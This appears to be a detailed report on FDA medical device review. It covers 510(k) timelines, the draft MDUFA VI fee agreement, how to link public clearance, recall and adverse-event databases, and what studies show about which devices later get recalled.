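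The 90-day goal for 510(k) reviews can reward a choice that lengthens the total wait. A reviewer with one small question left on day 89 can settle it by phone or email, which may take the review past day 90, or send a formal request, which stops the clock but puts the submission on hold. The FDA describes two 510(k)s from fiscal 2025 in which staff kept talking with the applicants and cleared the devices on days 91 and 98. Both count as missed deadlines, even though the applicants probably got their answers sooner than they would have after a formal request.

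It is harder to tell whether deadlines make reviews less thorough. The average 510(k) took 106 hours in fiscal 2024 and 104 in fiscal 2025, and the share of refusals stayed near 4%, so there is no sign that reviewers became less thorough after the layoffs. But the average could stay steady even if a hard case that needed 300 hours got only 150. Nearly every 510(k) has the same 90-day limit, however complicated the device, so a reviewer with several due in the same week must decide which gets extra time, and triage might help with that decision.

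The FDA checks one aspect of review quality, which is whether reviewers explain their requests. In an audit of letters sent in fiscal 2024, 87% of the deficiencies came with a statement of why they mattered, above the target of 80%. The draft agreement would raise the target to 95%. This check protects companies from vague or unnecessary questions, but it cannot show whether reviewers missed a question they should have asked.

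### The draft agreement for 2028 to 2032

The current fee law expires on September 30, 2027. The FDA and the industry have negotiated a draft of the next agreement, MDUFA VI, which the agency plans to send to Congress by January 15, 2027. Congress must pass a new law before the FDA can collect fees in fiscal 2028. Congress has renewed the program every five years since 2002, and it has a strong reason to do so again because the fees supply 60% of the review budget.

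The draft keeps the 90-day goal for 510(k)s. According to the FDA, the target for average total time would start at 128 days in fiscal 2028 and fall by four days a year to 112 in fiscal 2032. The target was already 112 days in fiscal 2025, and the FDA and the industry have been missing it. The new agreement would therefore loosen the target and return to 112 days only in its fifth year. MedTech Dive reports that the current agreement also began at 128 days. The target for PMAs would stay at 285 days.

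Hiring targets would disappear, along with the fee reductions the FDA can face for missing them. In their place, the agency would publish the number of CDRH employees in each office twice a year, and the number of new hires and the ratio of reviewers to managers once a year. These reports would have made the effects of the 2025 cuts much easier to follow. But they would give companies less leverage than hiring targets do, because the FDA could report a shortage without losing money.

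The draft also includes measures to control the growth in pre-submissions. The FDA would charge $2,000 for certain first requests and deduct it from the fee for the later application. Companies could use an online portal to ask simple questions that one reviewer could answer in about half an hour. Other changes would shift costs toward foreign companies and lower the fees for every type of application in fiscal 2028.

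Foreign regulators could eventually do some of the review work. By the end of fiscal 2028, the FDA intends to start a pilot in which a company submits the same device to the FDA and at least two foreign regulators at once. The agency would also look for ways to use parts of a trusted foreign regulator's scientific assessment while still making its own decision.

The trade group AdvaMed supports the agreement. Patient advocates have asked for more attention to the safety of devices after they go on sale. The draft does little about that, and it allows only premarket uses of the money for research on real-world evidence (data from ordinary medical care).

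The part most relevant to triage is resource capacity planning, which means forecasting the workload and matching staff to it. The FDA would publish a plan by March 31, 2029. From fiscal 2030 it would give the industry a yearly summary of each office's review capacity and the workload and estimated effort for each type of submission. This would make it easier to spot an office with too few engineers for its applications. But the summary would group all 510(k)s together, so it would not show which devices take the most time, or whether those are the ones that companies later recall.

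## Public records on devices and how to link them

The FDA publishes records of clearances, recalls and injuries in separate databases, so a researcher has to link them to find out whether a company later recalled a particular device. The link from a device to its predicates is the hardest to make, because the FDA publishes it only in the text of PDF documents. The agency's TPLC database combines several sources, but it groups them by type of device, not by application.

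| Source | What one row is | Years | What links it to other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) database | One cleared application | 1976 on | 510(k) number, product code |
| PMA database | One approved PMA or supplement | 1976 on | PMA number, product code |
| De Novo database | One classification order | Late 1990s on | De Novo number, product code |
| Classification database | One type of device | Current list | Product code |
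| Recall database | One recalled product | November 2002 on | 510(k) or PMA number, product code |
| MAUDE (adverse events) | One report from one source | 1991 on | 510(k) or PMA number, product code, device identifier |
| Device identifier database | One version or model of a device | Mid-2010s on | Device identifier, product code |

The FDA gives each type of device a three-letter product code. The code appears in all these sources, so it is the easiest link to use, but it can only connect a device to others of its type.

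### Clearances, approvals and device types

The FDA's *Downloadable 510(k) Files* go back to 1976, and the agency replaces them each month, usually on the 5th. The National Bureau of Economic Research offers the same data in formats for statistical software on its page *FDA Premarket Notification 510(k)*.

According to the FDA's *File Layout for Releasable 510(k)s*, each record gives the applicant's name and address, the dates of receipt and decision, the product code, the type of 510(k) and whether an outside organization reviewed it. There is no field for the predicate. The layout lists decision codes for refused and withdrawn applications, but those applications may not be in the data. The files cover only "releasable" 510(k)s, and the dataset that Zhalechian and colleagues built from FDA records contains only devices that the agency allowed onto the market.

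One field contains either "SUMMARY" or "STATEMENT". "SUMMARY" means the FDA can supply a document, written by the company, that describes the device and the evidence for it. For devices marked "STATEMENT", anyone who wants that information has to ask the company, so a program that collects predicates from published summaries will find none.

A PMA record gives the device's trade name, generic name, applicant and PMA number. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* page for RefluxStop, for example, lists it as an "implant, anti-gastroesophageal reflux" from the Maltese company Implantica. For PMAs and De Novo requests, the FDA's evidence summaries are usually more informative than the database fields, but researchers have to read them one by one.

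The classification database gives the name, medical specialty and device class for each product code, and shows whether the device type is an implant or supports life. It reflects current rules, so if the FDA has moved a device type from class III to class II since 2010, a researcher who links the current database to a 2010 application will give the device the wrong class.

Records of advisory panel meetings are the least structured source. The FDA posts briefing papers, summaries and transcripts for each meeting, and these can show what worried the experts about a device. The records help little in predicting recalls of 510(k) devices, because panels review so few of those devices.

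### Recalls

Each row in the recall database represents a recalled product, not a whole recall. If a company finds the same battery fault in five pump models, the recall can produce five rows, so counting rows overstates the number of separate problems.

Atalay and Yigit-Sert (2026), in *RecallRisk-BERT*, used 54,165 of these rows, dating from November 2002 to October 2025, after removing duplicates and incomplete records. Each row gives the product description, company name, reason for the recall, the FDA's view of the root cause, the recall class and the date the company began the recall. Class II recalls made up 87.5% of the rows and Class I recalls 7.9%, so a model trained to predict "any recall" learns mostly about moderate problems.

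The root cause was unknown, still under investigation or "Other" in 28.8% of the rows. A study trying to identify the recalls that a longer review might have prevented would therefore have to exclude these rows or guess their causes.

The FDA also publishes enforcement reports on recalls, which cover 2004 onward and are updated weekly, according to openFDA's *Device Enforcement Overview*. They include lot and serial numbers, which help show how much of a product the recall affected. New entries can appear as "Not Yet Classified" until the agency grades them, according to the FDA's *Enforcement Report API Definitions*. A count of Class I recalls for the last few months is therefore likely to be too low.

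### Adverse event reports

Each year the FDA receives more than two million reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve a device. For most of the past three decades it has stored them in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, or MAUDE. Manufacturers must report events they learn of, while patients and doctors can report voluntarily.

The FDA's *MDR Data Files* page offers MAUDE as separate tables for events, devices, patients, written accounts and problem codes, linked by a report number. The event table has a field for the 510(k) or PMA number, and the device table has fields for the brand, model, lot, product code and device identifier. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, MAUDE will contain four event records. Voluntary reports and hospitals' reports of malfunctions leave most of the event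 table blank, including the 510(k) number.

Researchers therefore often resort to linking records by name. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* describes a search of MAUDE by manufacturer and device name. Such a search can miss reports with a misspelled brand or an old company name, and it can include reports about a different version of the same product.

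The number of device records in MAUDE rose from about 863,000 for 2015 to 2.9 million for 2025. More devices are in use, and the rules on what companies must file individually have changed, so the increase alone does not show that devices became more dangerous. MAUDE has no count of the devices in use, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from it alone. *Safety of EndoAnchors in real-world use*, a study of an implant that helps hold artery grafts in place, relied on the manufacturer's estimate that doctors had used about 7,000 systems. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer* relied on the manufacturer's sales data.

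In 2026 the FDA launched a single Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) for all the products it regulates, and planned to move MAUDE into it by the end of May. AEMS publishes reports in real time, whereas the MAUDE download files change monthly. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the FDA is dropping some of the codes companies use to describe events. Anyone comparing counts of problem codes from before and after the move will need to check whether the coding change explains any difference.

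### Late and missing reports

Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report an event after learning of it. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared the date each company said it learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. It covered about 4.4 million manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022.

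| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

These figures come from BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, which gives a total of over 1.2 million reports not submitted on time. That total must include the 685,000 reports with unusable dates, some of which may have arrived on time. About 600,000 reports were definitely late, including 1,004 about deaths.

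Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on class III devices were late, compared with 6.9% for class I. A researcher who compared two devices using early adverse event reports could easily mistake a difference in how promptly manufacturers report for a difference in how often adverse events occur.

Other reports never reached MAUDE. From 1997 to 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports under its Alternative Summary Reporting Program. Companies used the program to report more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017, according to KFF Health News. The FDA ended the program in June 2019 and has since posted the reports it received from 1999 on, but as separate files, so a study that searches only MAUDE will miss them.

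The FDA has continued to accept summary reports from some companies under exemptions it did not make public, according to a news article about a study in The BMJ (Kenner, 2026, *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*). The study found that 57% of the summary reports used a code meaning that the company had identified no problem with the device or its use, and 38% gave "insufficient information" as the device problem. It also found that 11% were labeled as covering one event when they covered several, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

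These faults are a good reason to measure a device's safety by its recalls instead of by counting reports. But recalls depend partly on those reports, so if a company or the FDA learns of a pattern of failures a year late, the recall may also come late, or not at all.

### Device identifiers and openFDA

A unique device identifier is a code on a device's label. One part identifies the maker and the version or model, and another can identify the lot or the individual item. Companies enter the first part in a public FDA database, along with details such as whether the device is exempt from premarket review. If every recall and adverse event report used the identifier, no one would need to match records by brand name.

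The device identifier is often missing or hard to use. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* linked the identifier database to adverse event reports through product codes. This method can answer questions about a type of software, but it cannot show which company's version caused a problem. Devices that left the market before the identifier system began in the 2010s may have no identifier.

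openFDA is a free service that lets a program query many of these databases directly. openFDA's *Medical Device API Endpoints* lists separate services for clearances, classifications, recall enforcement reports, adverse events and premarket approvals. openFDA adds some common fields to the original records, because the underlying datasets use different identifiers. It does not correct the data, though, and it warns users to "assume all results are unvalidated".

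### Building a dataset of predicates and recalls

Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles, in *Electronic Companion to “Harmonizing Safety and Speed”*, describe how they connected each 510(k) device to its predicates:

1. They downloaded the list of devices cleared from 1976 to 2020. The old records matter because a recent device can have an old predicate.
2. The FDA does not offer the summaries as a bulk download, so they wrote a program that opened each device's web page, looked for a link labeled "Summary" and saved the PDF.
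3. The program searched each PDF for the letter K or P followed by six digits, the format of 510(k) and PMA numbers. If it found none, it converted the pages to images, ran text recognition and searched again.
4. The researchers read the documents that still gave no result. Some named the predicate without its number, and others had a typing error such as a missing digit. They accepted a match only if the name or corrected number agreed and the FDA had cleared the predicate before the new device.
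5. They also checked by hand any document in which the program had found more than ten predicates, and found no errors.

The dataset uses 510(k) numbers to link devices and their predicates to recalls from 2008 to 2021. It covers 31,904 devices with submissions from 2008 to 2020. Companies recalled 3,293 of these devices at least once.

Zhalechian and colleagues excluded about 3% of devices because they could not identify a predicate, mostly in early scanned documents. The share excluded ranged from 0.9% to 8.2% across medical specialties, although they describe the losses as proportional. Because so few devices are missing overall, this unevenness probably has little effect on the general results.

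The search pattern has other weaknesses. It can mistake a reference device, which only supports a test method, for a predicate because their numbers have the same format. It also misses De Novo numbers, which begin with "DEN". Someone will read the summary in step 4 if it cites only a De Novo predicate, but if it also cites a 510(k) predicate, the program records only the 510(k) predicate and nobody looks for the other. The researchers made spot checks and acknowledge that they may have missed some additional predicates.

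Linking recalls to clearances by 510(k) number also causes errors. The number is not always filled in in the recall data, according to AI Analytics, a site that republishes FDA data. If it is blank, the device appears never to have been recalled. A recall can also list several 510(k) numbers, and it then counts against all of those clearances, even if only one of them introduced the feature that caused the fault.

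Atalay and Yigit-Sert cite a study that mapped the network of predicates for 45,398 devices from 2003 to 2020. The *FDA Device Explorer API*, from the consultancy Innolitics, offers ready-made links, including a search for all devices that cite a given predicate, and keeps reference devices separate from predicates. This saves a great deal of work, but the user has to trust Innolitics' extraction.

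### From a recalled scanner to a row of data

A recall of Philips MRI equipment shows how the tables connect. Recall record 219772, in AI Analytics' copy of the FDA data, covers an upgrade called the Evolution 3.0T. The equipment includes MR elastography, which estimates the stiffness of organs such as the liver, and the stiffness values could be wrong under certain image settings. The record is dated April 14, 2026, and lists the root cause as "Under Investigation by firm".

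The product description in this record gives two model numbers but no 510(k) number. The next record, 219773, is for the Ingenia 1.5T scanner with the same feature, and its description lists 510(k) numbers. A program that extracted 510(k) numbers from the descriptions would link the Ingenia to its clearances but fail to link the Evolution.

| Table | How to find the device | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
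| Recalls | Record 219772 | Fault, date and cause |
| 510(k) clearances | 510(k) number field or, if blank, company and product name | Submission date, applicant's country and product code |
| 510(k) summary | 510(k) number | Predicates |
| Classification | Product code | Class II, radiology, not an implant, not life-supporting |
| Recalls again | Each predicate's 510(k) number | Earlier recalls of the predicates |
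| MAUDE | 510(k) number or brand name | Reports of wrong readings or injuries |
| Device identifiers | Model numbers 782143 and 782162 | The exact versions on sale |

In the finished dataset, the part of the row that describes the device and its outcome would be:

| Device | Specialty | Device class | Implant | Life-supporting | Recalled | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution upgrade 3.0T with MR elastography | Radiology | II | No | No | Yes | Under investigation |

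The researcher then adds columns for the predicates. Zhalechian and colleagues used the number and age of the predicates, how often they came from a different specialty or product code, and their recalls in each class. The team also scored how recent those recalls were by giving each one a weight and taking the average. The weight falls steadily from 1 for a recall on the day the company submits the new device to 0 for a recall ten or more years earlier.

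Suppose a device has two predicates, and the maker of one recalled it two years and seven years before the new submission. The recalls have weights of 0.8 and 0.3, which average to a score of 0.55. Without the older recall, the score would be 0.8. Fewer recalls can therefore produce a worse score, so a model should also include the number of recalls.

These columns should count only recalls that happened before the new device's submission date. Including a predicate's later recalls would make predictions look better than they could be in practice, because a reviewer reading the application could not have known about them.

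### What the public data leave out

The largest gap is unsuccessful applications, which the FDA cannot release under a federal confidentiality regulation, 21 CFR 807.95. Zhalechian and colleagues suggest that refusals are rare enough to reduce the risk of bias, though not to remove it. But refused, withdrawn and abandoned applications make up about 16% of the 510(k)s the agency accepted in fiscal 2024.

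A model trained on the remaining 84% learns which devices companies recall after the FDA has reviewed and cleared them. It has no examples of devices that reviewers stopped, which may be the ones a triage system most needs to recognize. Releasing the FDA's records of refused devices would not fully solve the problem, because those devices were never sold in the United States and nobody knows whether they would have failed.

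Most of the application is also missing from the public record. The public summary may mention a wear test in one sentence, while the reviewer had the full report. Two devices with the same product code and predicates can look identical in the public data even if one had much weaker test results. The reviewer's questions are missing too, so a researcher cannot tell whether a device was safe from the start or became safer because the FDA asked for a change. The recall rate of fully reviewed devices therefore may not hold for similar devices if their reviews are shortened.

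An archived list of FDA databases, *Medical Devices*, describes a pilot program that published some internal review memos for certain design changes to PMA devices. Nothing comparable covers ordinary 510(k)s. Without data on staff hours for each application, researchers can estimate how many applications a triage system would move to a shorter review, but not how much work that would save.

The number of devices in use affects recalls as well as adverse event reports. A rare fault is much more likely to appear in a widely used infusion pump than in one used in three hospitals. Some cleared devices may never go on sale, and a dataset built from clearances counts them as devices without a recall. A model could therefore rate devices as riskier just because they are widely used. The recall database has a field for the quantity distributed, but it is often approximate or missing, and unrecalled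 devices have no such record.

Recent devices have also had less time to be recalled. In Zhalechian and colleagues' data, 71.9% of the recalls came within four years of submission and 95.6% within nine. Their recall data end in 2021, so a device cleared in December 2020 was followed for only about a year. Some devices counted as unrecalled will have been recalled since.

The missing predicate links would probably be the easiest gap to fill. Predicate numbers are already public for most devices, so publishing them as a database field would reveal little confidential information. Since most companies now apply through the eSTAR template, the FDA may already have the numbers in machine-readable form.

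## What studies of recalls show about cleared and approved devices

Companies have recalled about one in nine of the devices the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route between 2008 and 2023. For devices with premarket approval (PMA), the share is closer to one in three. Researchers have linked some traits to a higher risk of recall, but in the largest study of predicates described here, the trait with the biggest effect applied to fewer than 1% of devices.

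### What a recall measures

All of these studies use recalls to measure safety, so the results depend on what leads to a recall. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers 3,934 recalls that companies began in fiscal 2020 through 2024. It counts each recall once, however many products it involved. Of these recalls, 88% were Class II, 9% were Class I and 3% were Class III. Manufacturers found the problem in 96% of cases. The FDA asked for one recall in those five years and ordered none, and it last ordered one in 1992.

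Recall data are mostly a record of what companies noticed and chose to act on. A company that investigates complaints carefully may recall a device that a careless one would leave on sale. GAO describes a warming blanket for hypothermia patients that sometimes overheated and burned their skin. The manufacturer had not reported the burns, and the FDA learned of them in 2023 by inspecting the factory. The agency sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the recall began that December. Without the inspection, a study might have counted the blanket as having no safety problem. FDA officials told GAO that overseeing recalls takes staff away from other work, including routine inspections, so a staff shortage could also reduce the number of faults the agency finds.

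Recalls also vary enormously in size and seriousness. These examples come from Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k) Pathway*:

| Device | Reason for recall | Recall class | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaseir laser | Label lacked a required "DANGER" symbol | II | 2 |
| GEM FlowCoupler implant | Instruction booklet could puncture the sterile packaging | II | 118 |
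| Synthes bone putty | Could catch fire if an electrosurgical tool touched it | I | 8,853 |
| Monocryl Plus suture | Packaging machine left a hole in the inner package | II | 287,892 |
| Natrelle tissue expander | Higher rate of a lymphoma linked to textured implants | I | 4,026,287 |

Most studies record only whether a company recalled a device at least once, so the recall of two lasers counts as much as the recall of four million tissue expanders. In a longer premarket review, a reviewer might have noticed the missing symbol or asked whether the putty was flammable. But the application is unlikely to have revealed the fault in the suture's packaging machine, since the suture's 510(k) number dates from 2020 and the recall from 2024.

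Some harmful devices are never recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. Bayer withdrew Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, without a formal recall. Laparoscopic morcellators, which cut up tissue so that surgeons can remove it through a small opening, can spread potentially cancerous cells inside the abdomen, but companies did not formally recall them either. The FDA published warnings and guidance, but most research would count both products as unrecalled.

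### Recalls by route to market

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA said could cause serious health problems or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had been cleared through 510(k), 21 (19%) had PMAs and eight (7%) were exempt from review. They concluded that the regulatory process needed reform. Zuckerman presented the study to a Senate committee in April 2011.

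The 71% is a share of recalls, though, not the likelihood that a 510(k) device will be recalled. The FDA was reviewing only about 1% of devices through PMA at the time, according to HMP Global Learning Network. If devices from every route had carried the same risk, PMA devices would have accounted for about 1% of serious recalls, but they accounted for 19%. The average PMA device therefore appears to have been more likely to have a serious recall than the average 510(k) device.

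In a later study of 137 Class I recalls of heart devices from 2013 to 2022, almost the same share of the devices, about 71%, had come through 510(k), according to MedTech Dive. This figure has the same limitation, because the study did not count devices that stayed on sale without trouble.

Dubin and colleagues started from all the devices instead. They listed every 510(k) clearance and original PMA from 2008 to 2017 and looked for recalls up to the end of 2019:

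| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Had a Class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

In the same study, the hazard, or the rate at which devices not yet recalled had a first recall, was 2.7 times as high for PMA devices as for 510(k) devices. For Class I recalls it was 7.3 times as high, but that estimate is based on only 16 PMA devices, so its 95% confidence interval is wide (4.4 to 12.1). Devices cleared through 510(k) still accounted for 97% of all recalls because they made up 99% of the devices.

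This does not mean that PMA review is worse at catching faults. PMA devices are riskier to begin with, and the FDA more often requires companies to study them after approval. The comparison would be fair only if similar devices had gone through both routes.

The FDA's record-keeping also raises the PMA figure. A significantly changed 510(k) device counts as a new device, but the FDA lists recalls of a PMA device under the original PMA number, even after many supplements. One "device" in the PMA column can therefore be a series of versions. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices Approved Through US Food and Drug Administration Supplements* found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall.

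Counting supplements as separate devices can reverse the result. Dubin and colleagues discuss an earlier study that put the chance of a Class I recall for PMA devices at 0.45%, lower than the 0.8% they found for 510(k) devices. The earlier study counted nearly 6,000 PMA devices in nine years, probably because it included supplements. Neither method is clearly right. A surgeon choosing an implant may care about the current version, while someone judging the original approval may want to know what happened to everything that followed from it.

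Whether a triage system is trained on all recalls or only serious (Class I) ones matters just as much. In Dubin and colleagues' data, companies recalled 10.6% of anesthesia devices and 10.7% of orthopedic devices, but 3.5% of the anesthesia devices had a Class I recall, compared with 0.1% of the orthopedic ones. A system trained on all recalls would treat the two specialties as almost equally risky, even though serious recalls were about 30 times as common for anesthesia devices.

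In the most recent overall figure, Dhawan and colleagues found that 11.1% of 48,376 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 were recalled. Among plastic surgery devices the rate was 6.2%, ranging from 4.1% for lasers and similar equipment to 14.6% for implants and fixation devices, a group of only 41. Much of the difference in recall risk therefore comes from the type of device. FDA reviewers already know the type, so a statistical model would have to add other information to be useful.

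### High-risk devices and the strength of their trials

Companies usually test PMA devices in clinical trials, so researchers can check whether devices with stronger trials have fewer recalls. The most recent study of this question, *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2026), covers 193 devices that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2023. According to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls of high-risk medical devices* (Craven, 2026), companies had begun serious recalls of 68 of the 193 devices (35.2%) by July 2025, and 20 devices (10.4%) had a Class I recall.

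A few traits went with more recalls:

| Trait | Type of recall | Devices with the trait | Devices without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports or sustains life | Serious | 46.7% | 30.1% |
| Supports or sustains life | Class I | 23.3% | 4.5% |
| Cardiovascular | Class I | 16.2% | 4.3% |
| FDA required a study after approval | Serious | 40.0% | 22.6% |

The last row probably reflects the FDA's judgment. The results suggest its remaining doubts about those devices were often justified, though the studies may also have uncovered some of the faults.

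Trial design was also linked to recalls, at least Class I recalls. Companies began such recalls for 33.3% of devices whose main trial had no control group, 12.4% of those whose trial used patients from outside the trial as controls, and 6.3% of those whose trial had a control group treated over the same period. Better trials may have kept unsafe devices off the market. But companies may also use trials without controls for devices that are hard to test otherwise, and those devices could be riskier whatever the trial design. The Class I group had only 20 devices, too few to separate these explanations.

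Mooghali and colleagues found no significant associations for the other traits they checked, which included breakthrough designation and whether an advisory panel had discussed the device. The panel result is hard to interpret because the FDA chooses difficult cases for panels, so an ordinary recall rate could mean that the panels helped. The study was also small enough to miss moderate differences.

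About 72% of the recalls had causes that the researchers classed as premarket, and the most common cause was a problem with design or selection (37.2%). A design can be flawed before approval without the flaw being visible in the application, so these recalls don't necessarily mean that reviewers missed something. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, while the main trials typically followed patients for six to nine months. A part that wears out in its third year would not have failed during most of these trials. The researchers concluded that the FDA needs stronger surveillance after devices go on sale, and suggested that health systems use device identifiers to track them.

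Closer review could probably help most with design faults. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices Approved Through US Food and Drug Administration Supplements*, a study of PMA supplements, found that device design was the root cause of 29% of all recalls but 53.5% of Class I recalls. Problems in how the company made the device (process control) caused about 11% of both.

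### AI-enabled devices and missing validation

Two studies of devices that use artificial intelligence examined whether a lack of clinical testing is associated with recalls. Most of the devices are for radiology, and the FDA cleared nearly all of them through the 510(k) pathway.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 devices against the recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), often more than once. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common reason, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices with no clinical validation in the FDA's public summary had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for specialty, type of company and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020.

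Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead these companies to launch products too early. Higher sales could also explain the difference. Public companies made nearly 99% of the recalled units, so their devices probably had many more users who could discover a fault. The study did not adjust for this.

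The second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, covered 903 devices, 43 of which companies had recalled by August 2024:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to have a recall, but the gap shrank when the researchers accounted for other traits. They estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year if it had no clinical study, compared with 3.7% if it had one. For devices with missing information, the hazard was 1.39 times as high as for devices with a study, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no difference. The researchers still reported this as a higher risk because they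 required only an 80% probability that the hazard was raised.

Hardware made a larger difference. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. The study counts recalls for electrical or mechanical faults, even when they have nothing to do with the device's algorithm.

The evidence that missing validation leads to recalls is therefore suggestive but weak. Both studies also relied on public summaries, which can leave out tests. FDA reviewers can see the whole application, so they don't need a model to detect a missing clinical study.

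### Predicates with recalls of their own

Researchers studying recalls of ordinary 510(k) devices have concentrated on predicates. In *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices Receiving 510(k) Clearance*, Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) used a program to extract predicates from public documents for 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. By the end of 2020, companies had begun Class I or Class II recalls of 4,007 of them (11.4%).

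The average device cited 2.6 predicates. About 94% of devices cited only predicates with no ongoing recalls, and 0.8% cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. Devices in the latter group had a 9.3 percentage point higher chance of a recall, roughly 20% instead of 11%. The 9.3-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 15.8 points.

The other effects were much smaller. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of predicates was associated with a 1.25 percentage point increase in the chance of a recall. A device that combines features from several older products may be harder to judge than one that closely follows a single predicate. An increase of one standard deviation in the age of the newest predicate was associated with a 0.78 percentage point decrease, perhaps because an older device's faults have had more time to emerge.

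These results are of limited use for triage because the strongest warning sign is rare. About 280 of the 35,176 devices cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. If a fifth of those devices were later recalled, they would make up only 1% to 2% of all the recalled devices, so even a perfect review of all 280 would have prevented few of the study's recalls.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, looked only at Class I recalls and found a much stronger link. They began with 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) route that had Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021, then traced connections in both directions.

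Tracing backward, they identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those devices (44.1%) had used a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Like Zuckerman and colleagues' 71%, this figure does not show how often devices without recalls use such predicates. Tracing forward to later devices provided that comparison. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later devices. Compared with matched controls, devices whose predicates had Class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

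This link has at least three possible explanations. The new device may have inherited a fault from its predicate. Both devices may belong to a type that often has serious recalls, such as ventilators, although the matching should have reduced this effect. Or the same company may have made both and recalled them together when it found a shared problem. Kadakia told the Yale Daily News, in *Yale researchers discover loophole in FDA medical device regulation*, that linking more data could show whether the new recalls had similar causes to the old ones. If they did, reviewers could ask each company how it had fixed its predicate's fault, which would take much less work than a longer review of the whole application.

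The law does little to discourage the use of recalled predicates, because it bars only predicates that the FDA removed from the market, not those that companies recalled themselves. A 2012 bill, the Safety of Untested and New Devices Act, was meant to change this but did not pass. A ban on all recalled predicates would be too broad, because it would also exclude devices whose only problem was a misprinted label or whose makers had already fixed the fault.

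### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

Equivalence claims can also form a chain, in which a new device relies on a predicate that itself relied on an older one. The best-known example is the ASR XL Acetabular Cup System, a metal-on-metal hip implant from DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The FDA cleared it in July 2008. According to the BMJ, DePuy recalled its ASR hip implants on August 24, 2010, after denying for years that they caused pain and disability. Metal debris from wear had caused a reaction that destroyed soft tissue around the joint and left some patients with long-term disability. DePuy told the journal that it had made "the appropriate decision to recall at the appropriate time".

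In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the implant's predicates, their predicates and so on, through a family tree of 95 different devices. Such chains can lead back to products that were on sale before 1976, many of which the FDA had never assessed for safety and effectiveness. Redberg, of UCSF, said in a 2013 article from the university that some of the older devices companies rely on in this way have been recalled or have left the market.

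Each clearance in a chain of predicates can look reasonable, and a reviewer may see no need for a clinical trial if a device differs little from its predicate. But small differences can add up to a large one, and the legal test does not require anyone to compare the newest device with the oldest. When a company combines parts of several predicates, each part may have been used in patients before even if the combination has not.

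The later comparisons show only that each device seemed no less safe and effective than the one before it. If no one tested the first device properly, these comparisons do not make up for the missing tests.

The hip was also a class III device, so the 510(k) test was not the only problem. Congress had always intended class III devices to go through PMA, and in 1990 it told the FDA to set a schedule for finishing the change. The FDA had still not finished in December 2012, according to Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted by RAPS. From 2003 to 2007, the agency cleared 228 class III devices through 510(k), according to the systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?*. In Zuckerman and colleagues' study, 13 of the 80 devices from the 510(k) route were class III, according to the same review.

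A PMA would have required DePuy to show that the hip itself was safe and effective. But a trial that followed a few hundred patients for several months could have missed the problem, because damage from wear can take years to appear.

Even this recall was only Class II. Dubin and colleagues judge that the hip implant had a much larger effect on public health than a surgical stapler that the FDA cleared in the same year, whose recall was Class I. A study of only Class I recalls, the most serious grade, would therefore miss one of the worst device failures of the period.

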